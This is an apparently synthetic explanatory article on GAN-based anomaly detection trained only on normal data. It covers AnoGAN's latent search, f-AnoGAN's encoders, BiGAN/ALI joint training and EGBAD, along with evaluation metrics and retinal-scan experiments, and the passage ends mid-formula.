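# Semi-supervised anomaly detection with adversarially trained encoders, and its use for out-of-distribution inputs

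## What does it mean to detect anomalies after seeing only normal data?

Anomaly detection means finding inputs that deviate from a normal pattern. Normal examples are usually plentiful but anomalies are not, so a common approach is to train a model only on normal examples and flag inputs that fit it badly. From 2017 onwards, researchers built such detectors from generative adversarial networks (GANs), neural networks that learn to produce synthetic examples resembling their training data. Most of these detectors add an encoder, a network that translates an input into the GAN's internal code, and flag inputs that the GAN reproduces poorly. Besides finding faults or threats directly, these detectors might warn when another learned system receives inputs unlike its training data.

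Airport baggage screening shows why a detector might be trained only on normal examples. Akcay, Atapour-Abarghouei and Breckon (2018) point out in *GANomaly*, which introduced one such detector, that dangerous items seldom appear in luggage, that images of them are hard to obtain in quantity, and that the threats change. A classifier trained on labelled images of pistols and knives may not detect a weapon with a new shape. A model trained on harmless luggage doesn't need examples of weapons, because it only has to detect that a bag looks different from the harmless ones, though how reliably it does so has to be tested.

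### Normal data, scores and thresholds

*Normal data* are the examples that define what is expected, here harmless bags. An *anomaly* is an input that does not come from the distribution of the normal data. The detector gives each input x an *anomaly score* A(x), which should be low for normal inputs and high for anomalies, and flags the input if the score exceeds a chosen *threshold* φ.

Whoever defines the task decides what counts as normal. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a "not-hotdog" detector, for which French and American hotdogs are normal, while steak, rice and cats are anomalies. Normal data need not be harmless. The KDD99 collection of network connections contains more attacks than ordinary traffic, so *A Survey on GANs for Anomaly Detection* (Di Mattia, Galeone and colleagues, 2019) treated the ordinary connections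 as the anomalies.

Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020) define anomalies by probability in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*. Let p⁺(x) be the density of the normal data at x, roughly how often normal inputs resembling x occur. The anomalies are all inputs with p⁺(x) ≤ τ for some small number τ, and any quantity that rises as p⁺(x) falls, such as −log p⁺(x), can serve as the score. Learning from normal data alone relies on what they call the concentration assumption, which is that normal inputs fill a small part of the space of possible inputs and anomalies may lie anywhere else. In a collection of cats, a score that measures only rarity cannot distinguish a dog, which comes from a different distribution, from a cat of a rare breed such as the LaPerm, which some authors would call an outlier.

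An operator can set the threshold φ without any anomalies by scoring normal inputs held back from training and choosing φ so that, say, 5% of them exceed it. This fixes the false-alarm rate, but the share of anomalies caught stays unknown until someone tests the threshold on anomalies. The right setting also depends on what happens after an alarm. Ruff and colleagues contrast a bank whose fraud analysts can investigate only a fixed number of alarms a day with a card company that automatically blocks a card at each alarm and so angers a customer whenever the alarm is false.

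### Two uses of "semi-supervised"

Researchers usually call these detectors semi-supervised, a term with two meanings in this field, as *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2019) notes. Most methods called semi-supervised, including GANomaly, train on labelled normal examples and no labelled anomalies. *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection* (2019) uses the term this way, describing semi-supervised methods as those whose training examples all have one class label. Other authors use it for methods that train on a few labelled anomalies and a large amount of unlabelled data. *RoSAS* (2023), for example, reports drastic improvements over unsupervised methods from using a few dozen known anomalies.

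Ruff and colleagues find it confusing to call training on only normal data "semi-supervised". They argue that entirely verified normal data are rare in practice, and that the modelling is effectively the same as in unsupervised detection, where the data are unlabelled and presumed to be mostly normal. Shi and Zhang (2023), in *AGAD*, defend the term, arguing that an unsupervised method should use no label information, whereas training only on normal examples requires someone to have sorted them out. Akcay and colleagues use "semi-supervised" in their title but describe their objective as training an unsupervised network. From here on, "semi-supervised" means training on data known to be normal, with no labelled anomalies.

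### Unusual inputs and inputs outside the training data

An *out-of-distribution* (OOD) input is one drawn from a different distribution than a learned system's training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) uses "OOD" as an umbrella term that includes anomaly detection, but the two tasks have different reference points. Anomaly detection tests whether an input is unusual compared with the normal data. OOD detection tests whether a trained model is being used outside its training data, so it always involves a second model, whose training set determines what is in distribution.

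Suppose the airport also runs a classifier that learned to name weapons from thousands of labelled images. A pistol is an anomaly for a detector trained on harmless bags, but an ordinary input for the classifier. A harmless bag seen through a new make of scanner doesn't interest the security officer, but it may be OOD for the classifier, whose answers then deserve less trust. Anomaly detection and OOD detection coincide when the normal data are the training data of the model that needs protection, which makes it possible to use an anomaly detector as an OOD detector.

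Surveys differ somewhat on how to distinguish anomaly detection from OOD detection. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, say that anomaly detection looks for perceptual anomalies, and OOD detection for inputs from categories the model has never seen. That distinction seems too simple, since Yang and colleagues count detecting both sensory anomalies, such as a scratch on a manufactured part, and semantic anomalies, such as a dog among cats, as anomaly detection. The corresponding terms for OOD inputs are *covariate shift*, where the appearance changes but the correct label does not, and *semantic shift*, where a new class appears. For Yang and colleagues, the difference is that anomaly detection treats the normal data as a whole, while OOD detection usually must also classify the in-distribution inputs correctly. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution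 Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, add that an anomaly may come from a sparse region of the training distribution, without any shift. They also describe the common division of semantic shifts into *near OOD*, where the new inputs resemble the training data in some way, and *far OOD*, where they are more distinct.

Both questions differ from asking whether the protected model will make a mistake. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) study runtime monitors for a network that finds the runway in images taken during landing. Runtime monitors are components that watch a deployed system and raise an alarm. Citing earlier work, the paper describes OOD detection as at best a rough proxy for model errors, because a model can handle some OOD inputs well and can fail on inputs well within its training distribution.

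### Autoencoders and GANs

The simplest neural network for learning normal data is the *autoencoder*. It consists of an encoder f, which compresses an input x into a short list of numbers called a *latent vector*, and a decoder g, which expands that vector into a copy of the input. Training adjusts both parts to make the copies of normal examples as close as possible to the originals. The anomaly score is the *reconstruction error*:

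A(x) = ‖x − g(f(x))‖²

The premise, as stated in *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of OOD detectors, is that an autoencoder trained only on normal examples will reconstruct normal inputs better than anomalies. *OOD-RL-Bench* also warns against treating the reconstruction error as a calibrated probability that something is wrong, since an expressive autoencoder can sometimes reconstruct OOD inputs well too. Normal inputs can also have a high error. In *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) observe that even a perfect copy shifted by one pixel produces a high error.

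Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, took a different route to modelling data, in which a second network does the judging. A *generator* G turns a latent vector z, drawn at random from a simple distribution p_z, into a synthetic example G(z). A *discriminator* D receives an example and outputs a number between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the example is real. They compare the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. Both networks train on the same quantity,

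V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

where the first average runs over real examples x and the second over random latent vectors z. Training adjusts D to make V large, which means outputs near 1 for real examples and near 0 for generated ones. It adjusts G to make V small, which means producing samples that D accepts as real. This is the minimax objective, min over G of max over D of V(D, G).

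For a fixed generator the best possible discriminator has a simple form. Write p_data(x) for the density of the real data and p_G(x) for the density of the generator's output. At each x, the discriminator's output y contributes p_data(x) log y + p_G(x) log(1 − y) to V. Setting the derivative with respect to y to zero gives p_data(x)/y = p_G(x)/(1 − y), and solving for y gives

D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_G(x))

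If an image is three times as likely under the real data as under the generator, D* is 0.75. If the generator matches the data exactly, D* is 0.5 everywhere. Goodfellow and colleagues prove that this match is the only global optimum of the game.

Although D tells real from fake, it is unreliable as a direct anomaly detector because its output does not measure how rare an input is. D* is a ratio, so it gives 0.75 both to an image with densities of 0.03 and 0.01 and to an image with densities a million times smaller. Where both densities are zero, which can easily happen for an anomaly, the formula is undefined and the theory places no constraint on D.

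Actual training also falls short of the ideal. The usual procedure alternates small updates of D and G, and *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the equilibrium analysis does not hold for finite networks and finite samples. Training can cycle or end in *mode collapse*, where many latent vectors yield nearly the same output. A collapsed generator leaves part of the normal data uncovered, and a detector built on it will have trouble with normal inputs from that part.

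Even a well-trained GAN provides neither a likelihood nor a latent vector for a given input. One can draw samples from p_G but cannot evaluate p_G(x) for a given bag. Goodfellow and colleagues estimated likelihoods indirectly, by fitting a smooth density to generated samples, but acknowledged that this does not work well in high dimensions. The generator maps only from z to x, and a plain GAN, unlike an autoencoder, has no encoder to map x back to z. Yet GAN-based detection, as Salehi and colleagues formulate it, rests on the hope that the generator can closely reproduce a normal input from some latent vector but cannot do so for an anomaly. The detector therefore has to find that vector, and AnoGAN, the first of these detectors, ran a separate search for every input.

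Ghojogh, Ghodsi and colleagues (2021), in *Generative Adversarial Networks and Adversarial Autoencoders*, warn against confusing two lines of research that use the word "adversarial". One concerns *adversarial examples*, inputs that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make a network err. In that literature, "adversarial training" means training on such inputs to make a network more robust. The other line concerns generative models. For the detectors described here, adversarial training means training a generator or an encoder against a discriminator, which gives no reason to expect resistance to adversarial examples.

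### Measuring a detector

Suppose a detector scores seven bags. Two contain weapons and score 0.9 and 0.5. The five harmless ones score 0.7, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

The most common measure is the *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate as the threshold changes. It equals the chance that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal input. For example, if the weapon bag scores higher in nine of the ten possible pairs of a weapon bag and a harmless bag, the AUROC is 0.9. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, regardless of the proportion of anomalies.

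The *area under the precision-recall curve* (AUPRC) depends on how many alarms are genuine. Precision is the share of flagged bags that contain weapons, and recall is the share of weapons flagged. Precision is 1 at the first weapon in the ranking and 2/3 at the second, and the usual way of computing the area averages these to 0.83. Guessing gives an AUPRC equal to the share of anomalies in the test set, here 2/7 or about 0.29. Yang and colleagues point out that some papers treat normal inputs as the class to detect, which in this example raises the AUPRC to 0.97 with no change in the detector.

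A third measure is the *false alarm rate at a fixed detection rate*. Catching both weapons requires a threshold just below 0.5, which also flags one in five harmless bags, a false alarm rate of 20%. Papers on OOD detection commonly fix the detection rate at 95%.

Now suppose there are fifty harmless bags with the same spread of scores. The AUROC is still 0.9 and the false alarm rate is still 20%, but the AUPRC drops to 0.58 because ten harmless bags now rank above the second weapon. Ruff and colleagues warn that AUROC can look too optimistic when anomalies are scarce, which matters when monitoring for rare events. This problem often doesn't show up in research datasets because anomalies are common in them. For example, 122,803 of the 230,275 image patches in the university baggage dataset that Akcay and colleagues used show weapons or parts of weapons.

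### Two opposite test protocols

Labelled anomalies are scarce, so researchers often make their own from image classification datasets. A popular choice is MNIST, which contains 70,000 small pictures of handwritten digits in ten classes. Akcay and colleagues and Di Mattia and colleagues treat one digit as anomalous and train on the other nine. In the benchmark that Yang and colleagues describe, one digit is instead normal and the other nine are anomalies, so the model trains on that one digit alone. Researchers repeat either procedure for each digit.

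Both protocols produce a table of ten scores, one per digit. In one, the score for the digit 2 measures how well a detector trained on every other digit picks out 2s. In the other, it measures how well a detector trained only on 2s rejects every other digit. With nine normal classes, the model has to cover varied images, and the anomalous class may closely resemble one of the normal ones. Akcay and colleagues attribute their lower scores on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, to this resemblance, as when cats are the anomaly and dogs are normal, or planes are the anomaly and birds are normal. With one normal class, the model has a single narrow concept to learn, but about a ninth as many images to learn it from. The AUPRC also depends on the proportion of anomalies in the test set. With ten equally large classes, random guessing scores 0.1 when one class is anomalous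 and 0.9 when nine are, so an AUPRC of 0.8 is strong in the first case and worse than guessing in the second.

OOD studies tend instead to treat all the classes of one dataset as in distribution and take the OOD inputs from a different dataset. An object from a different class is a rather special kind of anomaly. Ruff and colleagues caution that benchmarks built on such anomalies may represent real ones poorly, since they may never test for something as simple as noise in the image.

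## How can a GAN score an input it did not generate?

To score a new image x, a detector built on a plain GAN must first find a latent vector z whose image G(z) is close to x. Usually no latent vector reproduces x exactly. A 64×64 greyscale patch has 4,096 numbers and the latent vector has far fewer, so G can produce only a small fraction of all possible images, and even a new healthy patch will probably differ slightly from all of them. The score depends on how much x differs from the closest match.

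Schlegl, Seeböck and colleagues proposed AnoGAN, the first method for scoring an input that a GAN did not generate, in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection with Generative Adversarial Networks to Guide Marker Discovery* (2017). They wanted AnoGAN to find visible signs of disease, known as markers, without experts first having to outline examples. They worked with optical coherence tomography (OCT), an imaging technique for the retina. In OCT, a focused light beam measures how the layers of the retina reflect light at each depth (Wittmann, Seeböck and colleagues, *The Clinical Significance of Imaging Biomarkers Discoverable by Anomaly Detection Methods*, 2026). Adjacent measurements form a cross-section, and a series of cross-sections forms a three-dimensional volume.

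### AnoGAN's search through latent space

AnoGAN trains an ordinary GAN on patches of healthy retina and then freezes both networks. To score a new patch x, it draws a random latent vector z₁, generates the image G(z₁) and compares it with x. It then adjusts the latent vector over 500 steps to make the two images more alike.

The comparison has two parts. The *residual loss* adds up the differences between corresponding pixels:

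L_R(z) = Σ |x − G(z)|

The *discrimination loss* does the same for the discriminator features f, the activations of an inner layer of the discriminator:

L_D(z) = Σ |f(x) − f(G(z))|

The search minimises a weighted sum of the two,

L(z) = (1 − λ) L_R(z) + λ L_D(z), with λ = 0.1

In its simplest form, each step is z_new = z − η ∇L(z), where the gradient ∇L(z) points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest and η is a small step size. Backpropagation computes this gradient, as it does when a network is trained, but here the network's weights stay fixed and only the latent vector z changes. The loss after the last step is the anomaly score, A(x) = L(z₅₀₀), and the image of pixel differences |x − G(z₅₀₀)| shows where the anomaly is.

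A toy example shows how the search locates an anomaly. Suppose that images have three pixels, that all normal images are uniformly grey, and that the generator has learned this perfectly, so G(z) = (z, z, z). The new image is (0.2, 0.2, 0.9), and for simplicity the loss is only the sum of the absolute pixel differences. A search starting at z = 0.6 has a loss of 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 1.1. Lowering z improves the match at two pixels and worsens it at one, so the loss falls until z reaches 0.2. The closest normal image is then (0.2, 0.2, 0.2), and the score is 0.7, all of it from the third pixel. A uniform image such as (0.4, 0.4, 0.4) would score zero.

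The discriminator features' influence on the score depends on the sizes of the two losses as well as on the weight λ = 0.1. Both losses are sums, so their sizes depend on the number of pixels and features and on how large the features tend to be. This is why λ = 0.1 does not mean that the features contribute a tenth of the score, and the same λ could give them a large or a negligible influence in another network.

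A real generator is harder to search than the toy one because its loss can have many local minima, points from which every small step makes the match worse although a better match exists elsewhere. If the search gets stuck in one, a healthy patch may receive a high score. The same patch may also receive different scores from different random starts. *Unsupervised Learning of Anomaly Detection from Contaminated Image Data* (2019) notes that ADGAN, another early detector, starts the search from several points. This lowers the risk of a bad start but multiplies the computation.

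### The first experiment on retinal scans

The AnoGAN researchers trained their GAN on one million 64×64 patches from 270 OCT volumes of healthy retinas. They tested it on 8,192 patches from 10 further healthy cases and 10 diseased ones, and compared AnoGAN with three alternatives. The first kept the search but used an older discrimination loss from other researchers' work. As Di Mattia and colleagues describe it, this loss passes the generated image to the discriminator and penalises the image if the discriminator doesn't classify it as real. The older loss therefore measures how realistic G(z) looks, while AnoGAN's measures how closely its features match those of x. The second alternative was an adversarial autoencoder, here an autoencoder whose training also involves a discriminator. The third used no reconstruction and scored each patch by the discriminator's output.

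| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| AnoGAN | 0.89 |
| Same search with the older discrimination loss | 0.88 |
| Adversarial autoencoder | 0.73 |
| Discriminator's output alone | 0.72 |

The low result for the discriminator's output fits the earlier point that this output does not measure how rare an input is. The top two rows are nearly equal, so the way the discriminator was used in the search made little difference. The AnoGAN paper notes that the pixel residual alone accounts for most of the detection performance.

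The test covered only 20 cases, and patches from one eye resemble one another, so the experiment is smaller than the number of patches suggests. A difference of 0.01 could easily reverse with other patients. The 0.16 gap between AnoGAN and the adversarial autoencoder is harder to attribute to chance, but it depends on how well the researchers tuned the autoencoder, which was competing with their own method.

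The residual images also served the original purpose of finding markers. According to Wittmann and colleagues, AnoGAN identified accumulations of fluid, small bright spots called hyperreflective foci, and other anomalous regions, even though no one had annotated such regions for training.

The main drawback was speed. Scoring the 8,192 test patches took about 4.1 million search steps, each of which runs both networks forwards and backwards. *Adversarially Learned Anomaly Detection* (2018), which introduced the faster detector ALAD, calls such a search impractical for large datasets or real-time use. Di Mattia and colleagues add that the GAN's training does not account for the need to invert the generator later, and that the score is hard to interpret because it has no upper limit. The last objection seems minor, since neither the AUROC nor a threshold set on held-out normal images requires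 a fixed scale.

### f-AnoGAN: learning the inversion once

Schlegl, Seeböck and colleagues (2019) replaced the search with an encoder in f-AnoGAN ("fast AnoGAN"). Their published code first trains a GAN on normal images, then trains an encoder E with the generator and discriminator frozen, and finally scores new images. The encoder maps an image to a latent vector in a single pass, so scoring takes one run of the encoder, one run of the generator and a comparison, instead of 500 search steps.

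f-AnoGAN also uses a different kind of GAN, the *Wasserstein GAN*. Its discriminator outputs an unrestricted number instead of a probability, and training adjusts it to make

E[D(x)] − E[D(G(z))]

as large as possible, on the condition that D(x) never changes faster than x itself. The largest value it can reach is the Wasserstein distance between real and generated data, which is the average distance one would have to move the generated examples to turn their distribution into the real one. The generator learns to reduce this distance. In practice, a *gradient penalty* enforces the condition approximately by adding a cost when the slope of D departs from 1.

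A one-dimensional case shows the advantage of the Wasserstein distance. Suppose that every real example is 0 and every generated one is some other number θ. With a perfect discriminator of the original kind, the original objective V equals zero whether θ is 5 or 0.01, so it gives the generator no signal that θ is getting closer to 0. The Wasserstein distance is |θ|, which shrinks steadily as the generator improves. f-AnoGAN does not require a Wasserstein GAN, however. *Prediction of cardiovascular events after carotid endarterectomy*, a study that applies f-AnoGAN to pathology images, uses StyleGAN2, a later image generator, alongside a Wasserstein GAN.

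### Three ways to train the encoder

f-AnoGAN compares three ways of fitting an encoder to the frozen generator. Each is named for the path the data takes, with "i" for image and "z" for latent vector.

The *ziz* encoder learns from generated images. Training draws a random latent vector z, generates G(z), and asks the encoder to recover the vector:

L_ziz = (1/d) ‖z − E(G(z))‖²

where d is the length of the latent vector. The correct answer is known exactly, and the supply of examples is unlimited. But the blogger 말해보시개 (2021), in *f-AnoGAN*, a Korean summary of the paper, points out that this encoder never sees a real image during training, and that its accuracy suffers even on normal ones. The loss also measures the wrong distance for the purpose. An encoder can come close to the right latent vector and still produce a noticeably different image if the generator is sensitive in that region.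 For a similar reason, *Unsupervised Learning of Anomaly Detection from Contaminated Image Data* compares images when training its own encoder, since its anomaly score depends partly on a distance between images.

The *izi* encoder learns from real normal images. It maps x to a latent vector, the generator turns that vector back into an image, and training reduces the average squared difference between the n pixels:

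L_izi = (1/n) ‖x − G(E(x))‖²

This is an autoencoder with the GAN's generator as a fixed decoder. Here the correct latent vector is unknown, so the encoder can output any vector that gives a good pixel match. As 말해보시개 explains, these vectors may come from parts of latent space that the GAN rarely sampled in training. The resulting images can match the input pixel by pixel without looking like real retinas, so anomalies may leave only a small residual.

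The *izi_f* encoder, which became the standard version of f-AnoGAN, adds the discriminator features to the izi loss. *AutoQC-Bench*, a benchmark for quality control in microscopy, writes the loss for one image as

L_izi_f = (1/n) ‖x − G(E(x))‖² + (κ/n_d) ‖f(x) − f(G(E(x)))‖²

where n_d is the number of features and κ sets their weight. An encoder that produces an unrealistic image now pays for it if the discriminator's inner layer responds differently to that image than to the original. The same formula, applied to a new input, gives the anomaly score A(x), and the absolute pixel differences again locate the anomaly. Unlike AnoGAN's score, this one averages over pixels and over features, so the balance between the two parts no longer depends on how many of each there are.

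### What changes when an encoder replaces the search

An encoder speeds up the search, but it can also give different results on anomalies. In the toy example, an encoder could output the first pixel as the latent vector, or the third, or the average of all three. Each choice reproduces every uniform image perfectly, so training on normal images does not favor any of them. On the anomaly (0.2, 0.2, 0.9), the first encoder gives the same result as the search, a total difference of 0.7 at the third pixel. The second reconstructs the image as (0.9, 0.9, 0.9), which doubles the total difference to 1.4 and places it at the first two pixels, which were normal. The average gives a total difference of about 0.93, spread over all three pixels.

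For a given generator and difference measure, an encoder cannot achieve a lower score than a search that finds the best latent vector. But the encoder has learned to come close to the best match only on normal images, so anomalies may stand out more than they would after a thorough search. Their scores and estimated locations then depend on how the encoder happens to extrapolate.

*Anomaly detection in Hyper Suprime-Cam galaxy images with generative adversarial networks* (2021) combined the two approaches by using an encoder to make a first guess at each image's latent vector and then refining that guess with 10 gradient steps. The score usually settled before the tenth step. The method avoids most of the computation in AnoGAN's search, which starts from a random vector, but still fits the latent vector to each image.

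### Results on retinal scans

The f-AnoGAN experiment resembled the earlier one but used more test patches. *(2019)f-AnoGAN*, another Korean summary (Park, 2022), reports about 850,000 training patches from 270 healthy volumes, and about 70,000 test patches from 10 healthy and 10 diseased scans. Before extracting patches, the researchers evened out the brightness of each volume, isolated the retina and flattened its curvature. This removed variation unrelated to disease that the generator would otherwise have had to learn.

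f-AnoGAN reached an AUROC of 0.93, according to 말해보시개. It did better than a plain autoencoder, an adversarial autoencoder, a model that learns its encoder jointly with the GAN, and a score based on the Wasserstein GAN's discriminator. Among the three encoders, izi_f had the best AUROC, precision and specificity, the share of normal patches that a detector correctly leaves unflagged. The ziz encoder had the best sensitivity, the share of anomalies caught. Since moving the threshold trades one of these for the other, the AUROC is the better guide to which encoder separates the patches best. All three encoders worked with the same trained GAN, which makes this comparison a fair test of the training methods.

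The rise from AnoGAN's 0.89 to 0.93 is harder to attribute to any one change, because the researchers replaced the search and also changed the type of GAN, the scoring formula and the number of test patches. In a separate test, two retina specialists could not distinguish the generated patches from real ones. That is good evidence that the generator's images are realistic, but it could still fail to produce some kinds of healthy retina.

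Another group found a similar gain when it retested the methods on retinal scans. *Sparse-GAN* (2019) reports a test AUROC of 0.882 for f-AnoGAN, 0.846 for AnoGAN and 0.783 for a plain autoencoder, although AnoGAN had higher sensitivity than f-AnoGAN (0.917 against 0.871). The paper also proposes a competing method, which reached 0.885 on the validation scans, against 0.849 for f-AnoGAN. f-AnoGAN's lead over AnoGAN is more credible than the new method's lead, because the group had no obvious reason to favour f-AnoGAN over AnoGAN.

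False positives in such experiments can be real anomalies. Park notes that the annotations used to judge f-AnoGAN's localisation cover only some of the possible anomalies. If the detector marks a region that no expert has outlined, it may have made a mistake or found an unfamiliar sign of disease, but the evaluation counts both as false positives. This is a problem for a method meant to discover new markers, and only further examination of the flagged regions can resolve it.

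In their review, Wittmann and colleagues, three of whom also worked on f-AnoGAN, consider the method's single-pass mapping fast enough for real-time use. They caution that it was evaluated on small-scale scans instead of the full-width scans usual in clinics. A small patch shows little of the surrounding tissue, and a later method that builds on f-AnoGAN processes the whole image to preserve the arrangement of the retinal layers. The review also finds that retinal anomaly detectors of all types work best on markers with sharp boundaries and strong contrast, such as pockets of fluid. Subtler changes, such as a slight loss of reflectivity in one layer, may remain difficult to detect.

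f-AnoGAN remains a common point of comparison in this field. Two studies of retinal scans from 2026, *Anatomy-Aware Unsupervised Detection and Localization of Retinal Abnormalities in Optical Coherence Tomography* (2026) and *Learning Pathology-Sensitive Representations for Unsupervised Retinal OCT Anomaly Detection* (2026), both use it as a baseline for newer methods.

One objection to AnoGAN also applies to f-AnoGAN. The generator finishes training before the encoder starts, so its training does not favor a latent space that is easy to invert.

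## How is an encoder trained together with the GAN?

An encoder and generator that train together can adapt to each other, which may give the generator a latent space that is easier to invert. Two groups independently published the same design for this joint training in 2016. Donahue, Darrell and Krähenbühl called it the *bidirectional GAN*, or BiGAN, in *Adversarial Feature Learning*. Dumoulin, Belghazi and colleagues called it ALI, after the title of their paper, *Adversarially Learned Inference*. Both groups mainly wanted latent vectors that would help with other tasks, such as classifying images. Two detectors from 2018, EGBAD and ALAD, apply the design to anomaly detection.

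### A discriminator that judges pairs

A BiGAN consists of a generator G, an encoder E and a discriminator D. The discriminator receives an example together with a latent vector. Some of these pairs come from the encoder and have the form (x, E(x)), a real example and its encoding. The others come from the generator and have the form (G(z), z), a generated example and the random latent vector behind it. D outputs the estimated probability that a pair came from the encoder, and all three networks train on

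V(D, E, G) = E[log D(x, E(x))] + E[log(1 − D(G(z), z))]

where the first average runs over real examples and the second over random latent vectors. Training adjusts D to make V large, and E and G together to make it small.

Each training step draws a batch of real examples and an equal number of latent vectors. The encoder processes the examples, the generator processes the vectors, and the discriminator scores the resulting pairs. In practice, both groups train the encoder and generator on a version of the objective with the labels swapped, because the original gives them almost no gradient once the discriminator can easily tell the two kinds of pairs apart.

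E and G must become inverses of each other to fool a perfect discriminator, even though training never computes G(E(x)) or E(G(z)) and the objective contains no reconstruction error. Suppose the generator turns latent vector 3 into a flawless picture of a rucksack, but the encoder maps that picture to 7. The pair (rucksack, 7) can then come only from the encoder and (rucksack, 3) only from the generator, so a perfect discriminator identifies the source of both with certainty. A pair (x, z) is ambiguous only if both sources could have produced it, which requires z = E(x) and x = G(z). Substituting one equation into the other gives x = G(E(x)) and z = E(G(z)).

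This differs from the adversarial autoencoder that AnoGAN and f-AnoGAN were compared with. Dumoulin and colleagues explain that its discriminator receives only latent vectors, and a separate reconstruction loss links each vector to its image.

### What the optimum guarantees

Let p_E(x, z) be the density of the encoder's pairs and p_G(x, z) that of the generator's pairs. The derivation for a plain GAN carries over, and the best possible discriminator is

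D*(x, z) = p_E(x, z) / (p_E(x, z) + p_G(x, z))

Inserting D* into the objective gives 2 JS(p_E, p_G) − log 4. The Jensen-Shannon divergence JS measures how much two distributions differ and is zero only if they are identical. The minimum is therefore −log 4, and E and G reach it exactly when both kinds of pairs have the same distribution. At this minimum, D* is 0.5 everywhere, the generated examples have the same distribution as the real ones, and the encodings of real examples have the distribution p_z. Donahue and colleagues also prove that a deterministic encoder and generator are inverses of each other at the minimum, except possibly on a set of inputs with probability zero.

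The papers that introduced EGBAD and ALAD print the second term of the objective as 1 − log D(G(z), z), which must be a misprint for log(1 − D(G(z), z)). With the printed term, V equals a constant plus the integral of (p_E − p_G) log D, so D could make V arbitrarily large by outputting values close to 0 wherever p_G is greater than p_E. *Adversarially Learned Anomaly Detection* also gives the D* above as the ideal discriminator, and that D* follows from log(1 − D). Di Mattia and colleagues print the objective correctly.

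The theorem guarantees that a perfectly trained BiGAN would reproduce every normal input exactly, but the guarantee doesn't extend to anomalies because the training pairs contain none. As with f-AnoGAN, the result for an anomaly depends on how the encoder extrapolates.

### Why training falls short of the optimum

Donahue and colleagues warn that training may never reach the optimum, and in their experiments the encoder E and generator G were rarely exact inverses. Dumoulin and colleagues found that reconstructions were as sharp as other GAN images but often changed an object's position, colour or style, and in extreme cases the object itself. Reconstructions of CIFAR-10 photographs were worse than those of simpler images, which they attributed to the model not having fully fitted the data. Inaccurate reconstruction is a serious fault in an anomaly detector, because a harmless bag reconstructed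 as a different harmless bag receives a high score.

The BiGAN objective is part of the problem. Donahue and colleagues show that, with a perfect discriminator, it acts like an autoencoder loss that rewards only exact reconstructions, so a near miss scores no better than a completely wrong image. The squared error of f-AnoGAN's izi encoder, by contrast, falls steadily as the reconstruction improves. A real discriminator is less strict, but the BiGAN objective still has no term that directly measures the distance between G(E(x)) and x.

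If the encoder and generator are partly random, as in ALI, even a perfect match between the two kinds of pairs does not ensure good reconstructions. *ALICE* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with two images, x₁ and x₂, and two latent values, z₁ and z₂, all equally common. Suppose the encoder maps x₁ to z₁ and x₂ to z₂ with probability δ, and otherwise maps each image to the other latent value. Suppose also that the generator maps z₁ to x₁ and z₂ to x₂ with probability δ, and otherwise maps each latent value to the other image. Both kinds of pairs then have the same distribution for every δ, so no discriminator can tell them apart. But encoding x₁ and decoding the result returns x₁ only with probability δ² + (1 − δ)². This is 1 if δ is 0 or 1, 0.82 if δ is 0.9, and 0.5 if δ is 0.5.

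Deterministic networks rule out such solutions in theory, but Li and colleagues argue that these networks make the distributions harder to match. They also tested training stability on two-dimensional points in five clusters, running each method with 576 combinations of architectures and settings. The quality of ALI's samples varied widely between runs. Even in the run with the best samples, ALI often reconstructed a point in the wrong cluster. Their own method, which adds a reconstruction term, produced good samples in 77% of runs.

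*Theoretical Limitations of Encoder-Decoder GAN architectures* (Arora, Risteski and Zhang, 2017) proves that a discriminator of limited size can fail to detect a useless encoder. The construction assumes images with a little random noise, for example in every hundredth pixel. The encoder returns the noisy pixels as the latent vector z. The generator stores a limited number of real images, uses z to pick one, and writes z into its noisy pixels. Every pair of image and latent vector then contains a realistic image whose noise matches z. If the discriminator has p parameters, roughly p/ε² stored images, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to bring the objective within ε of its optimum.

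In this construction, the latent vector contains no information about what the image shows. Encoding a generated image recovers its latent vector exactly, but encoding a real image and decoding the result usually gives a different image with the same noise. A detector built on such a model would give high anomaly scores to normal inputs. Arora and colleagues do not determine whether training avoids these solutions in practice.

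The evidence that joint training beats adding an encoder later is also limited. Dumoulin and colleagues trained ALI and a plain GAN ten times each on points in 25 clusters. ALI covered 13.4 clusters on average and the GAN 10.4, but the standard deviations were 5.8 and 9.2, so the difference could easily be due to chance. They then took the best model of each kind and fitted two encoders to the GAN. One learned to recover the latent vectors of generated points, like f-AnoGAN's ziz encoder, and the other trained against a discriminator of pairs. The ALI model gave better results than either, partly because the GAN had missed some clusters.

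Donahue and colleagues compared BiGAN with a ziz encoder, which learns to recover latent vectors from generated images, by classifying images from their latent features. The two did equally well on MNIST, and BiGAN did slightly better on natural photographs. The comparison did not include an encoder that learns from real images and discriminator features, such as f-AnoGAN's standard izi_f encoder. On retinal scans, f-AnoGAN did better than a model with a jointly trained encoder, so joint training has no general advantage for detecting anomalies.

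### EGBAD: a BiGAN as an anomaly detector

Zenati, Foo and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient GAN-Based Anomaly Detection*, introduced EGBAD, which trains a BiGAN on normal data and then scores each new input in a single pass. The score has the same structure as AnoGAN's:

A(x) = α L_G(x) + (1 − α) L_D(x), with α = 0.9

The first part, L_G(x) = ‖x − G(E(x))‖₁, adds up the absolute differences between the input and its reconstruction. Zenati and colleagues tried two versions of the second part. The *cross-entropy* version uses the discriminator's output for the input and its encoding:

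L_D(x) = −log D(x, E(x))

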